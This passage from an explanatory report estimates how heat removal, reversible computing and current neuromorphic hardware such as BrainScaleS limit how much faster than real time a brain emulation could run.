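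Estimates of how much further CMOS can improve differ a lot. Ho and colleagues calculate that the best possible chip could perform 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, about 200 times better than chips in 2023. Frank (2022), in *The Reversible Computing Scaling Path*, is less optimistic. He starts from about two electronvolts, the least energy that protects the smallest possible transistor from thermal noise, and scales it up to what a working circuit needs. Fast logic uses transistors 10 to 20 times wider than the minimum, and each signal drives about two transistors in each of about three gates. Stray capacitance in the transistors doubles the energy, and the wires double it again. The result is about 1,000 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10^-16 joules, per logic signal.

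Ho and colleagues' best chip would use only slightly more than that for an entire 4-bit operation, which by their count switches at least 30 transistors. Their estimate is much lower because they allow a transistor to switch with as little as 3 × 10^-20 joules, ten times the Landauer bound, and treat circuit overheads as uncertain. Sandia National Laboratories' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* supports Frank, although he works at Sandia. It reports that the minimum energy of a transistor's gate fell from about 1,000 attojoules in 1997 to about 5. Roadmaps project only one more halving, and thermal noise rules out more than a fiftyfold reduction.

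### How much heat coolers can remove

A typical chip gives off up to about 100 watts per square centimetre. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Nanoelectronics* compares this with the filament of a light bulb and puts the surface of the Sun at about 6,000 watts per square centimetre.

Chips that produce more heat need liquid cooling. Electronics Cooling's *In-Package Direct-on-Chip Liquid Cooling with Lid-Compatible Manifold* (2025) reports that the chipmaker TSMC has removed more than 3 kilowatts by cooling a chip directly with liquid. Babar (2025), in *Next-Gen Cooling*, describes a cooler from Peking University that removed 3,000 watts per square centimetre, half as much as the surface of the Sun gives off, while its pumps used only 0.9 watts per square centimetre. The cooler has three layers etched into silicon. The first spreads water evenly across the chip, the second sprays it at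 the hot surface through tiny nozzles, and the third carries it away through channels with sawtooth walls.

The chip still heats up by as much as 65 degrees at 1,000 watts per square centimetre, according to Electronics For You's *Three layer microfluidic device cools small electronics*. If the rise were proportional to the heat, it would be almost 200 degrees at 3,000, which ordinary processors couldn't survive. The researchers had in mind power electronics made from materials such as silicon carbide, which tolerate higher temperatures.

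The most ambitious design that Frank and Knight discuss is Drexler's, which nobody has built. It uses pipes that branch repeatedly into smaller ones, like blood vessels. Drexler estimated that they could remove at least 10,000 watts of heat per square centimetre from a slab up to a centimetre thick.

### Volume and surface

A machine produces heat throughout its volume but can only get rid of it through its surface. Frank and Knight express this in terms of the entropy that erased bits create, all of which has to leave the machine eventually. If the material carrying it away holds at most ρ bits per cubic metre and moves at speed v, at most ρv bits can cross each square metre per second. A machine with an outer surface of area A can therefore erase at most

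ρvA

bits per second. The machine's thickness doesn't appear in this formula, so beyond a certain point, adding more layers of processors doesn't make the machine any faster.

The limit on heat removal can be high. A coolant that stored one bit in every atom-sized volume and moved at 1 metre per second would remove 10^26 bits per second through each square centimetre, or about 290 kilowatts of heat at room temperature.

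Earley derives the same law from heat. If the best available cooling removes φ watts per square metre, the machine can't use more than φA watts. A conventional computer erases information at every step, so its speed grows with its area. If it is large, only as much of it as would fill a thin outer shell can compute at full speed, and the rest is useful only for things that release very little heat, such as storing data. Small machines avoid this problem because they have a lot of surface for their volume. For a ball that produces P watts per cubic metre, the heat produced is (4/3)πR³P and the heat removed is at most 4πR²φ, so the largest radius at which the whole ball can run at full speed is

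R = 3φ/P

Folding a machine's surface into fins or wrinkles doesn't get around this limit, even though it can give the machine far more surface than a smooth ball of the same width. To explain why, Earley imagines the machine wrapped tightly in a convex surface, with no dents. Heat that leaves a fold still has to pass through the wrapping, so the area of the wrapping sets the limit.

Pipes running through the machine have a similar problem, because the coolant has to enter and leave through the outer surface. Water absorbs 4.2 joules per cubic centimetre for each degree it warms, so water that warms by 50 degrees and flows at 1 metre per second carries 21 kilowatts through each square centimetre of the pipe's cross-section. Pipes can therefore greatly increase φ and the size of machine that can run at full speed. Beyond that size, however, doubling the machine's width still allows only four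 times as much cooling for eight times the volume.

### Cooling by radiation

A machine in space with no coolant can only radiate its heat away. A perfectly black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg uses this to calculate the largest possible ball:

R = 3σT⁴/P

This assumes that heat spreads easily through the inside of the ball. He takes 3,600 kelvin as the highest temperature because molecular matter melts above it. The table gives his results and the corresponding radii at room temperature.

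| Heat output | Maximum radius at 3,600 K | Maximum radius at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| 100 watts per cubic centimetre | 29 cm | 14 micrometres |
| Human brain (0.0143 watts per cubic centimetre) | 2 km | 10 cm |

Cooling the surface to a twelfth of the temperature makes the maximum radius about 20,000 times smaller. Sandberg concludes that running hot allows far more computing power, since the total for the largest ball grows as T^12. But no existing processor works anywhere near 3,600 kelvin, so the right-hand column is the realistic one.

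A ball with the volume of a brain has a radius of about 7 centimetres, so at normal speed it could barely cool itself by radiation. This works only in cold surroundings like deep space, because in a room the ball would absorb almost as much radiation as it gave off.

A faster machine would have to shrink or spread out. If each subjective second takes the same energy at any speed, P grows in proportion to S and the maximum radius falls as 1/S. At S = 1,000 and 300 kelvin, a ball with the brain's energy efficiency could have a radius of at most 0.1 millimetres. The alternative is to carry the heat to separate radiators. One-sided radiators at 300 kelvin would need an area of 44 square metres at S = 1,000 and 44,000 square metres, about six football pitches, at S = 1,000,000.

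### Making room for coolant

Coolant has to get from the middle of a machine to its surface, and the pipes take up space that processors could have used. Sandberg models this by treating the ball as a series of thin shells. Each shell needs enough pipe to carry away the heat from everything inside it. If pipes carry X watts per square metre of their cross-section, the volume V of processors within a radius R follows

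dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X

In a large ball, V approaches 4πR²X/P. The total heat, PV, is therefore the ball's surface area times X, so the model reproduces the area law. The fraction of the ball that computes falls as 1/R. Signals also have to travel further because the pipes push the processors apart.

Sandberg's example uses processors made of quantum dots, tiny structures that each hold a few electrons. The processors produce about 62 kilowatts per cubic metre, and he sets X at 100 kilowatts per square metre. In a ball with a radius of 1 kilometre, they would fill about 20 million cubic metres, or half a percent of the ball. Sandberg gives 7.7 million, which doesn't follow from his formula. If the processors produced a thousandth as much heat, they could fill 86% of the ball.

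His value for X is low because he assumes a temperature difference of only about one degree. The water in the earlier example warms by 50 degrees and carries about 2,000 times as much heat.

### A brain-sized machine

Suppose a machine has the brain's volume of 1.4 litres and uses 20 joules per subjective second, as the brain does. If it were a sphere, its surface area would be about 600 square centimetres. The last column shows how much water would have to flow through it to carry away the heat if the water warmed by 50 degrees.

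| S | Power | Heat through each square centimetre of surface | Water needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 kW | 33 W | 0.1 litres per second |
| 100,000 | 2 MW | 3,300 W | 10 litres per second |
| 1,000,000 | 20 MW | 33,000 W | 95 litres per second |

Cooling would be easy at S = 1,000, since the surface would have to shed only a third as much heat per square centimetre as a typical chip does. Peking University's cooling rate of 3,000 watts per square centimetre would be enough for S of about 90,000, and Drexler's design would be enough for about 300,000. At S = 1,000,000, each square centimetre would have to shed more than five times as much heat as a square centimetre of the Sun's surface does.

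That comparison doesn't rule out S = 1,000,000, because flowing water can carry away much more heat than a glowing surface can. But if the water flowed at 1 metre per second, the pipes leading in and out would need a total cross-section of 1,900 square centimetres, three times the ball's whole surface. According to Sandberg's equation, the ball would have to grow from 14 to 26 centimetres across to make room for them, which would almost double the distance signals travel. With his own much lower value for X, it would be 8 metres across, too wide for long-range signals to arrive on time.

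Pumping the water faster would allow a smaller machine but use more power. The heat also has to get from the circuits into the water. Each cubic centimetre of circuitry would produce 14 kilowatts, so even if coolers could remove 3,000 watts per square centimetre, the machine would need a cooled surface about every 2 millimetres.

These figures assume the machine is as energy-efficient as the brain. At the H100's efficiency, the reference brain would produce 9 to 35 times as much heat, and cooling of 3,000 watts per square centimetre would limit S to a maximum of only about 2,600 to 10,000.

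### Ways to reduce the problem

The most direct remedy is to use less energy per operation. With the same cooling, halving the energy doubles the possible S. One way to save energy with existing transistors is to lower the voltage. Frank and Edwards calculate that under tight power limits, a chip does the most work per unit area at about half the voltage at which its transistors normally turn on, and that this can increase throughput almost 25-fold. But transistors switch much more slowly at such low voltages. The chip makes up for this by keeping more gates active at once, which doesn't help with steps that must run in sequence.

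Spreading the machine out gives it more surface but makes signals travel further. To shed a thousand times as much heat with the same cooling, a machine must be about 32 times as wide. The extra distance hardly matters if the processors work on unrelated tasks. Frank and Knight consider a harder case, a simulation of N × N × N cells in which each cell affects only its neighbours. Over N steps, one cell's state can influence about N⁴ later updates. In a time t, signals from that cell reach a region whose surface grows as t². Because heat must leave through that surface, the region can perform at most about t² updates per second and t³ in total. The time needed for N steps therefore grows at least as fast as N^(4/3), or N^(1/3) per step.

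A machine can achieve this by placing its processors about N^(1/3) times further apart than they would otherwise need to be. With a billion cells (N = 1,000), each step takes about ten times as long as it would if heat were no problem. If the machine has to stay compact, with a width that grows only in proportion to N, each step takes about a thousand times as long. Spreading out would slow a brain emulation more than it slows this simulation, because many of the emulation's signals have to cross the whole machine instead of just reaching a neighbour.

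A machine cooled far below room temperature can use superconducting circuits. Frank and Knight describe a kind, developed by Konstantin Likharev's group, that could use as little as 10^-18 joules per operation at 5 kelvin, a hundredth of what a modern transistor uses. Some have run at more than 100 GHz, over 20 times the clock rate of ordinary processors.

Refrigeration cancels the energy saving, as it does for erasing bits. Pumping one joule of heat from 5 kelvin to room temperature takes at least 59 joules of work, and Frank assumes that large superconducting systems in practice need about 1,000 times the energy their circuits use. With that overhead, each operation takes 10^-15 joules in total, ten times as much as an ordinary transistor operation. But most of this energy turns into heat in the refrigerator, which can stand outside the machine, where there is plenty of space.

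But the smaller amount of heat inside the machine is harder to remove. Superfluid helium, which flows without friction, is one of the few coolants available near absolute zero. Sandberg calculates that at about 1.9 kelvin it carries only 1.2 watts per square centimetre along a pipe one metre long, compared with 21,000 watts for the water in the earlier example. Pumping ordinary liquid helium through the machine could remove more heat, but the helium could warm by only a few degrees before the circuits stopped superconducting. A superconducting machine would therefore have to be spread out or run below its top speed unless its circuits produced very little heat.

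## Reversible computing as a way around the heat limit

Better cooling raises the limit that heat sets on S, but a machine can also avoid producing most of the heat. To do this, its logic must stop erasing information, so that the Landauer bound no longer applies, and its circuits must recover the energy of each signal instead of turning it into heat.

### Logic that can run backwards

An AND gate erases information because three of its four input combinations produce a 0. A reversible gate gives every input combination its own output. The best-known example, the Toffoli gate, has three inputs, A, B and C, and three outputs. It leaves A and B unchanged, and flips C if A and B are both 1.

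| A, B, C before | A, B, C after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Each input to a Toffoli gate gives a different output, so the input can always be recovered from the output. A second Toffoli gate undoes the first. If C starts as 0, it ends as A AND B. If A is 1 and C is 0, the gate copies B into C. With enough spare bits set to 0 or 1, Toffoli gates can perform any calculation that ordinary gates can.

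The drawback is that leftover bits pile up. After computing A AND B, the machine still holds A and B, and a long calculation leaves billions of such bits behind. According to Earley's *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021), Landauer described this gate in 1961 but concluded that the leftover bits would fill the computer's memory.

In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to clear a calculation's intermediate results without erasing information. The machine first runs the calculation forwards and keeps every intermediate result. It then copies the answer into blank memory and runs the calculation backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blanks. Only the original input and the copied answer remain.

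Bennett's method doubles the number of steps and needs enough memory to store every intermediate result. He later reduced the memory by splitting the calculation into segments and saving the machine's state at a few checkpoints. The machine clears old checkpoints by uncomputing them. In Earley's example, a calculation of eight segments takes 27 stages, each of which computes or uncomputes one segment, and the machine never holds more than five checkpoints, including its starting state. A calculation that would ordinarily take T steps takes about T^1.58 steps with this method, while the memory grows only as log T. Bennett also found more elaborate versions that bring the exponent as close to 1 as one likes.

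The extra steps needn't slow a mind down. Once the machine has copied a result, one set of circuits can start on the next step while another runs the previous one backwards. The basic method then takes twice the hardware instead of twice the time. The delay is harder to avoid in the version with checkpoints, which has to clear some old checkpoints before it has room for new ones. In the example, it therefore doesn't reach the end of the eighth segment until stage 14.

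### What a mind must still erase

Bennett's method leaves the original input in memory. In a brain emulation, the input to each step is the brain's previous state. Because minds forget things, the new state doesn't always contain enough information to reconstruct the old one. The machine must then either store the old state forever or erase it.

A reversible computer can reduce heat by erasing bits less often. For example, it could run the reference brain forwards for a subjective day, copy the final state, run the day backwards and then erase the state it started from. If the emulation has 10^17 bits of memory, the machine erases 10^17 bits per subjective day instead of 10^17 per subjective second. At a speedup of S = 1,000,000, counting only the forward run, the Landauer minimum falls from 290 watts to about 3 milliwatts.

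The day's intermediate results would fill 86,400 times as much memory as the emulation. With Bennett's checkpoints, the machine could split the day into 1,024 segments of 84 subjective seconds and use only about 100 times the emulation's memory. But it would need 59,049 stages, or about 58 per segment.

In the long run, the machine needs to erase even less. A deterministic calculation can't create information, so once its memory has stopped growing, the machine only has to discard as much as comes in from outside, less whatever it sends out. If the senses supplied ten million bits per subjective second, the minimum power at S = 1,000,000 would be about 29 nanowatts. To get near this, the machine would have to uncompute over centuries of subjective time or work out the brain's earlier states from its later ones. It would also have to imitate the random noise in neurons with a formula, because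 truly random bits are new information too.

### Adiabatic switching

Reversible logic saves little energy by itself. An ordinary transistor circuit loses CV²/2 whenever it switches, whether or not its logic is reversible. That loss is tens of thousands of times the Landauer bound.

Ordinary circuits lose so much because they connect a wire at 0 volts directly to a supply at full voltage. Adiabatic switching raises the supply voltage gradually, so that it is never far above the voltage of the wire. If charging takes a time t, the current is CV/t, and the heat it produces in a resistance R is

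(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × RC/t

Frank (2021) points out in *Reversible Computing* that switching a circuit gradually, over a time t, reduces the ordinary energy loss by a factor of t/(2RC). RC is roughly the time the circuit needs to charge when nothing slows it. A hundredfold saving therefore requires a switching time of 200 RC.

The supply must also recover the energy afterwards, which is why the logic has to be reversible. To lower a wire gradually from 1 to 0, the supply has to start at the wire's present voltage, so the circuit must still have a record of whether the wire holds a 1. Without that record, the circuit can only connect the wire to a fixed voltage, which wastes the energy. Frank's two rules for designers are never to close a switch that has a voltage across it and never to open one while current is flowing through it.

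The loss per step is proportional to speed, so power grows as the square of speed, as it does for fast erasures. Earley explained the benefit to FirstPrinciples: two chips at half speed do as much work as one at full speed for half the power. (Earley says that halving the clock rate cuts the energy to a quarter, but this is true of the power. The energy per step only halves.)

Slowing a circuit down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak a little current all the time, and the longer a step takes, the more energy is lost to leakage.

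Frank's *Introduction to Reversible Computing* compares technologies by dividing the energy lost per step by the number of steps per second. A cell copying its DNA adds about 1,000 letters per second and loses about 40 kT on each, which gives roughly 1 electronvolt per kilohertz. Frank estimated 0.77 electronvolts per kilohertz for a chip from the 1990s and 0.003 for a later one with transistors 180 nanometres long. At 1 GHz the later chip would lose 3,000 electronvolts per step, about five times as much as a modern transistor loses without energy recovery. Frank also lists proposed replacements for the transistor that would lose 10^5 to 10^12 times less.

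### The crossover speed

Suppose an irreversible machine uses a power P_i to run a mind at S = 1, and a reversible machine uses P_r. If each irreversible step loses the same energy at any speed, the first machine uses P_i × S. The second loses more per step as it speeds up, so it uses P_r × S². The reversible machine runs cooler as long as

S < P_i/P_r

and hotter above that.

For the reference brain, 10^17 ordinary transistor operations per subjective second use 10 watts at S = 1. A reversible machine needs at least twice as many operations, because it also runs everything backwards. The energy lost per operation depends on how quickly the circuit has to switch, not how often. With the earlier guess of 10^7 sequential transitions per subjective second, each transition can take 100 nanoseconds at S = 1, or 10 MHz. Frank's 180-nanometre technology would then lose 30 electronvolts per operation,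 about 1 watt in total. It would produce less heat than the irreversible machine only below S = 10.

A replacement that cut losses by a factor of 10^5, the smallest reduction in Frank's range, would use 10 microwatts at S = 1, which would move the crossover to S = 1,000,000.

| S | Irreversible machine | Reversible machine with improved devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 W | 10 microwatts |
| 1,000 | 10 kW | 10 W |
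| 100,000 | 1 MW | 100 kW |
| 1,000,000 | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| 10,000,000 | 100 MW | 1 GW |

If cooling limits both machines to the same power, the reversible machine's maximum S is the geometric mean of the irreversible machine's maximum and the crossover speed. A brain-sized machine that sheds as much heat per unit area as a typical chip, 100 watts per square centimetre, can shed 60 kilowatts. That allows S = 6,000 for the irreversible machine and about 77,000 for the reversible one. With Peking University's cooler, which removes 30 times as much heat, the figures are 180,000 and about 420,000, so reversibility raises the maximum by a larger factor when cooling is poor.

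Spreading the work over more hardware raises the crossover. If k times as many circuits each run at 1/k of the speed, total power falls by a factor of k and the crossover rises by the same factor. But the machine also gets larger, so signals have further to travel.

Spreading the work only helps with steps that can happen at the same time. The 10^7 sequential transitions still have to happen in order, and adiabatic switching makes each of them slower. If RC is one picosecond, a hundredfold energy saving takes 200 picoseconds per transition, which limits S to 500. Without energy recovery, one-picosecond transitions would allow S = 100,000. The improved devices in the table would have to switch in a tenth of a picosecond to reach S = 1,000,000 at all.

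### Larger reversible machines

The three *Engines of Parsimony* papers work out what replaces the area law when a large machine is reversible but can still lose heat only through its surface.

The main result follows from the way adiabatic losses grow with speed. Fill a volume V with processors that each run at speed v. Their total heat grows as Vv², and it can't exceed what the surface A can shed. The highest v is therefore proportional to √(A/V), and the total rate of computation, Vv, is proportional to

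√(AV)

The total speed of a reversible machine shaped like a ball of radius R grows as R^(5/2), compared with R² for an irreversible machine. Doubling the radius multiplies the reversible machine's total speed by 5.7 instead of 4, although each processor slows to 71% of its previous speed. Frank had found this law earlier for adiabatic machines, and Earley argues that no classical or quantum computer can exceed it. At the density of water, the law holds up to a radius of about 400 million kilometres, where gravity begins to have an effect.

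Earley applies the law to a computer made of molecules in water. Thermal motion moves each molecule forwards and backwards through its steps, and a weak chemical drive makes forward steps slightly more likely. The bias b is the probability of a forward step minus that of a backward step. In one example, a ball with a radius of one metre sheds 500 watts per square metre of surface. It contains molecules 10 nanometres wide that each take one step per second in either direction. The available power allows a bias of about 0.4.

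The ball would make about 1.7 × 10^24 steps of net progress per second. If one such step replaced each of the reference brain's erasures, this would be enough for more than ten million minds at normal speed. But each molecule would take 2.5 seconds to make one such step, so a mind that needs 10^7 sequential steps per subjective second would take more than nine months to complete that second.

A quantum design might avoid this slowdown. If the machine repeatedly checks whether it is still in a valid state, the chance of finding an error grows as the square of the time since the last check, so checking twice as often halves the total number of errors. This is a form of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement keeps a system from changing state. Earley calculates that it would let a smaller number of processors, proportional to √(AV), run serial or parallel work at the same speed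 regardless of the machine's size. The rest of the volume could hold memory. If the machine is too warm or can't check often enough, the area law applies again.

Faults inside the machine are another reason to expect the area law at large sizes. Radioactive decay, for example, damages molecules throughout the volume, and repairing them erases information. The heat from repairs grows with V, so beyond some size the surface can't remove it fast enough.

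### The cost of communication

The √(AV) law assumes that the processors work independently, but the parts of a brain emulation don't. In Part II of the series, Earley compares two molecular processors that need to exchange information to wagons on crossing railway tracks. Each wagon controls a barrier on the other's track, and neither can pass until both are at the crossing. A wagon that arrives first can't wait there, because waiting isn't reversible, so it will probably roll back. The chance of finding a given wagon at the crossing is roughly b, and the chance of finding both there is roughly b².

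If b is 0.01, a processor makes one step of net progress for every 100 steps it takes, but two processors exchange information only once in about 10,000 steps. A processor that sent one message for every 100 net steps of its own work would spend about half its time on messages. When d processors have to interact at the same time, the delay grows as 1/b^d.

Larger machines have a smaller bias, so communication slows down more than calculation does. Since b is proportional to √(A/V), the total rate of exchanges among all the processors grows as V × b², and therefore as A. If a reversible machine did almost nothing but communicate, its speed would grow with size no faster than an irreversible machine's. Part I suggests that this penalty would be smaller for a quantum machine, but Part II argues that it is the same for every kind of reversible computer.

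Earley proposes two remedies. The machine could let only a few processors communicate at once and give them a larger share of the power. Alternatively, a quantum Zeno machine could run all its processes in turn on effectively one very fast processor, as a conventional computer does when it switches between programs. The first remedy would be hard to apply to an emulation, because billions of neurons exchange signals every subjective second.

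Sharing memory creates a similar problem. Part III considers molecular processors that take blank memory from a common pool and return it later. Taking a unit changes the pool's entropy, and the weak drive can overcome only a small change. In the simplest arrangement, the processors can use only a fraction of about 2b of the memory, or 2% when b is 0.01. Earley examines several alternatives and concludes that they all need extra energy. A scheme that automatically supplies the right amount of energy slows each exchange by a factor of about 1/b.

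### Computers that coast

A reversible computer could escape these trade-offs if it ran on its own momentum. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined one made of billiard balls on a frictionless table. A ball represents a 1 and its absence a 0, and the balls perform logic by bouncing off each other and off fixed walls. Fredkin's student Andrew Ressler designed an entire processor that would work this way. It would need no power after the first push, and its speed could grow in proportion to its volume.

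Bennett calculated that a billiard-ball computer would soon go wrong. Each collision magnifies tiny errors in the balls' paths, so even with perfect balls and a perfect table, the gravity of shifting gas in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise their motion within a few hundred collisions. Heat and vibration would do so much sooner. The machine could correct the errors, but only by discarding information, which the design was meant to avoid.

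Frank's group at Sandia has tried to make such machines less sensitive. In their design, pulses of magnetic flux travel along superconducting circuits and arrive at each device one at a time rather than colliding. Small timing errors then add up instead of multiplying. By 2021 the group had simulated a one-bit memory cell of this kind, built a version of it, and was planning an experiment to measure its energy losses.

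Another possibility is to make the losses from adiabatic switching fall faster as switching slows. When a quantum system changes slowly, it tends to stay in its lowest energy state. The probability that it jumps to a higher state, whose energy it then loses as heat, falls exponentially with the switching time. If the loss were 1% of the signal energy, doubling the switching time would reduce it to 0.01% instead of 0.5%. This could raise S considerably, since switching slightly slower would produce much less heat.

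Subhash Pidaparthi and Craig Lent simulated this effect in a tiny two-state switch. Based on their work, Frank thinks that a well-isolated switch could have very low losses even at fairly high speeds, with enormous practical consequences. Earley emphasises that the ordinary linear relation returns when the switch exchanges heat with its surroundings, and doubts that the exponential saving is usable outside a very narrow range of conditions. Both agree that the linear relation holds for slow switching. The simulation left out most of the equipment that would drive the switch, so it remains unclear whether a complete computer could stay in the fast, exponential range.

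### Reversible hardware so far

Researchers at MIT built three reversible processors between 1996 and 1999. The first, an 8-bit design called Tick, used reversible logic but ordinary switching. The next two, FlatTop and Pendulum, were adiabatic.

The most prominent recent chip is Ice River, from the London company Vaire. Earley co-founded Vaire and Frank now works there, so two of the main theorists of reversible computing have a commercial interest in its success. In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank describes Ice River as the first chip to combine reversible logic with an oscillating on-board power supply. In a test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

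Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that Ice River uses 22-nanometre technology and handles data at 500 MHz, and that Vaire is aiming for 1 GHz. It gives Ice River's energy recovery factor as 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, where anything above 1 is a net saving. If the factor is the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by the energy Ice River used, 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which matches the figure in Science News.

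These results come from Vaire's own demonstration. Science News quotes outside engineers who find the chip promising, but it doesn't mention any independent measurement. One of the engineers, Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University, calls adiabatic computing "a slow process". Cooler chips can sit closer together to make up for the lower speed, but using more chips costs more.

A factor of 1.41 would raise S by at most 41% where heat is the limit. The adder wasn't Vaire's best effort, though. In *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had concentrated on the power supply and kept the logic simple, and would focus more on logic in its second chip. As of late September 2026, the news on Vaire's website consisted of press coverage and an award for Earley, with no new measurements.

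The company's forecasts are far more ambitious. Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology* (2025) reports that Vaire expects a future power supply with a tiny mechanical resonator to recover 99.97% of its energy, and that Earley hopes for a 4,000-fold performance improvement within 10 to 15 years. The 99.97% applies only to the resonator. The transistors and wires it drives would also lose energy, and those losses would rise with speed.

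Other designs save much more energy but run much more slowly. In Sandia's 2020 simulations of a simple adiabatic circuit, each 180-nanometre transistor lost 43 electronvolts per cycle at 1 MHz, compared with the roughly 1,000 electronvolts per logic signal that Frank expects from the best conventional chips. If each cycle completed one of the 10^7 sequential transitions, the 1 MHz circuit could run the reference brain at only a tenth of normal speed (S = 0.1), while Ice River's 500 MHz would allow S = 50.

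Superconducting circuits have the lowest losses. A group at Yokohama National University has made working reversible chips from quantum flux parametrons, which store a bit as the direction of a current in a superconducting loop. Frank reports that, in simulations at about 10 MHz, each operation loses less than 4 × 10^-23 joules, the Landauer bound at 4 kelvin. Allowing 1,000 times as much for refrigeration, each operation would take less than 4 × 10^-20 joules, about 2,600 times less than an ordinary transistor operation.

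At 10 MHz, these circuits would run the reference brain at S = 1. If they could run faster and their losses stayed proportional to speed, they would use less energy, including for the steps they have to run backwards, than ordinary transistors up to about S = 1,300. They would also release very little of that energy inside the cold part of the machine, where it is hardest to remove.

### Hanson's reversible emulations

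Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em* that emulations will run on reversible hardware. He expects them to use much less energy than human brains at the same speed, and to spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling.

The even split follows from the linear losses. Suppose a circuit costs h per second to rent, and at speed v each step uses energy and cooling that cost ev. A step then costs

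h/v + ev

A slower circuit uses less energy per step but costs more in rent, because each step takes longer. The total cost per step is lowest when the rent and energy costs are equal, at v = √(h/e). If energy became four times as expensive, the best speed would halve and each step would cost twice as much.

A mind that wants to run faster can rent more circuits and keep each one at its best speed. A subjective second then costs the same at any S, so the cost per second of clock time grows in proportion to S. Hanson thinks this probably holds up to at least a million times human speed. But it holds only if the circuits can complete the sequential steps in time. With 10^7 of these steps per subjective second, S = 1,000,000 would require a best speed of at least 10^13 steps per second, thousands of times faster than today's processors.

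Beyond that point, the circuits have to run faster than their best speed. At k times the best speed, the cost per step rises by a factor of

(k + 1/k)/2

which is 1.25 at twice the best speed and about 5 at ten times. The same formula covers an emulation that speeds up briefly without renting more hardware, as Hanson expects some to do. Working at double speed for an hour would cost only 25% more per subjective second, although it would produce four times as much heat while it lasted.

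Conversation is more complicated on reversible hardware. An emulation that receives a message can't reversibly clear it from memory by itself, because only the sender can recompute it. The emulation has to uncompute every thought that resulted from the message, then return the message when the sender, also running backwards, reaches the moment of sending it. Hanson expects emulations to agree on a period within which they will reverse their exchanges. People can't take part in this, so an emulation would eventually have to erase whatever it heard from them.

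## How fast existing brain-like and artificial systems run

Several kinds of machine already imitate networks of neurons faster than real neurons work, though nobody presents any of them as a mind. They run far slower than the speed of light, quantum mechanics and the Landauer bound allow. In most of them, the main delays come from fetching data from memory and passing messages between chips. S means the same for a simulated piece of brain tissue as for an emulation.

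### Neurons made from analog circuits

The fastest of these machines is BrainScaleS, developed mainly at Heidelberg University. Each of its neurons is an analog circuit whose continuously varying voltage follows nearly the same equations as the voltage across a biological neuron's membrane, so the machine doesn't have to calculate what the neuron does.

The speed comes from the size of the circuit's components. A membrane stores charge, so it acts as a capacitor. If a current I flows into a capacitance C, changing the voltage by V takes

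t = CV/I

A smaller capacitance or a larger current therefore speeds everything up. Charge also leaks away faster when the capacitance is smaller or the conductance of the leak, g, is larger, because leaking takes a time of about C/g. A neuron with a capacitance of 200 picofarads and a leak of 10 nanosiemens has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A circuit with a hundredth of the capacitance and a hundred times the conductance has a time constant of 2 microseconds, which is 10,000 times shorter (S = 10,000).

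BrainScaleS is fast partly because its designers chose large currents to make its analog circuits more precise, according to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015). Circuits that combine such currents with capacitors small enough to fit on a chip run 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than biology and can't slow down enough to interact with the world in real time.

The first version, BrainScaleS-1, occupies a whole silicon wafer, 20 centimetres across, with 384 connected chips. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) gives its capacity as nearly 200,000 neurons and about 44 million synapses, and its speed as S = 10,000. All the circuits work at once, so a network that fills the wafer runs as fast as one that uses a small part of it.

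Researchers have run smaller networks on the wafer than its capacity suggests, because a realistic neuron has thousands of inputs and needs several of the wafer's neuron circuits joined. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, adapted a standard model of a small patch of cortex with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. To fit it onto the wafer, they cut it to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, less than 1% of the original connections. They then ran it for 53 minutes, or just over a subjective year, and the firing rates at the end were still similar to those in a conventional simulation. The whole system uses at most 2 kilowatts.

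*Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020) describes two obstacles to running such circuits much faster in the second version, BrainScaleS-2. The first is the capacitance at each neuron's input. Most of it comes from the long wires that collect current from the neuron's synapses, so the designers divided the synapses into four blocks to keep those wires short. The second is that up to 64 neurons share one input line. Each spike on the line triggers a 4-nanosecond current pulse, and the line needs another 4 nanoseconds to switch to the next sender, so it can carry 125 million spikes per second, or about 2 million for each of 64 neurons. At S = 1,000, each neuron could therefore fire about 2,000 times per subjective second, which is far more than it needs, but at S = 100,000 it could fire only about 20 times.

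### Getting spikes on and off the wafer

The factor of 10,000 applies to activity that stays on the wafer. Each of the 48 control chips around the wafer handles up to 4,096 neurons. If 4,096 neurons each fire ten times per subjective second, they produce 410 million spikes per second of clock time. At 32 bits per spike, that is 13 gigabits per second, but the cable from each control chip to the host computer carries only one gigabit per second.

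To get around this, the BrainScaleS host loads the input spikes into memory next to the wafer before a run starts and collects the recorded output afterwards, according to *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues, 2026). Each control chip can store 125 million input spikes. For 1,000 neurons that each receive ten spikes per subjective second, that is enough input for 3.5 subjective hours, or 1.25 seconds of clock time.

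The links between the wafer and the control chips are too slow to record every spike. Each link carries 18 to 25 million spikes per second for 512 neurons, or only 3.5 to 5 spikes per neuron per subjective second. In their most active networks, Schmidt and colleagues recorded only 30 neurons.

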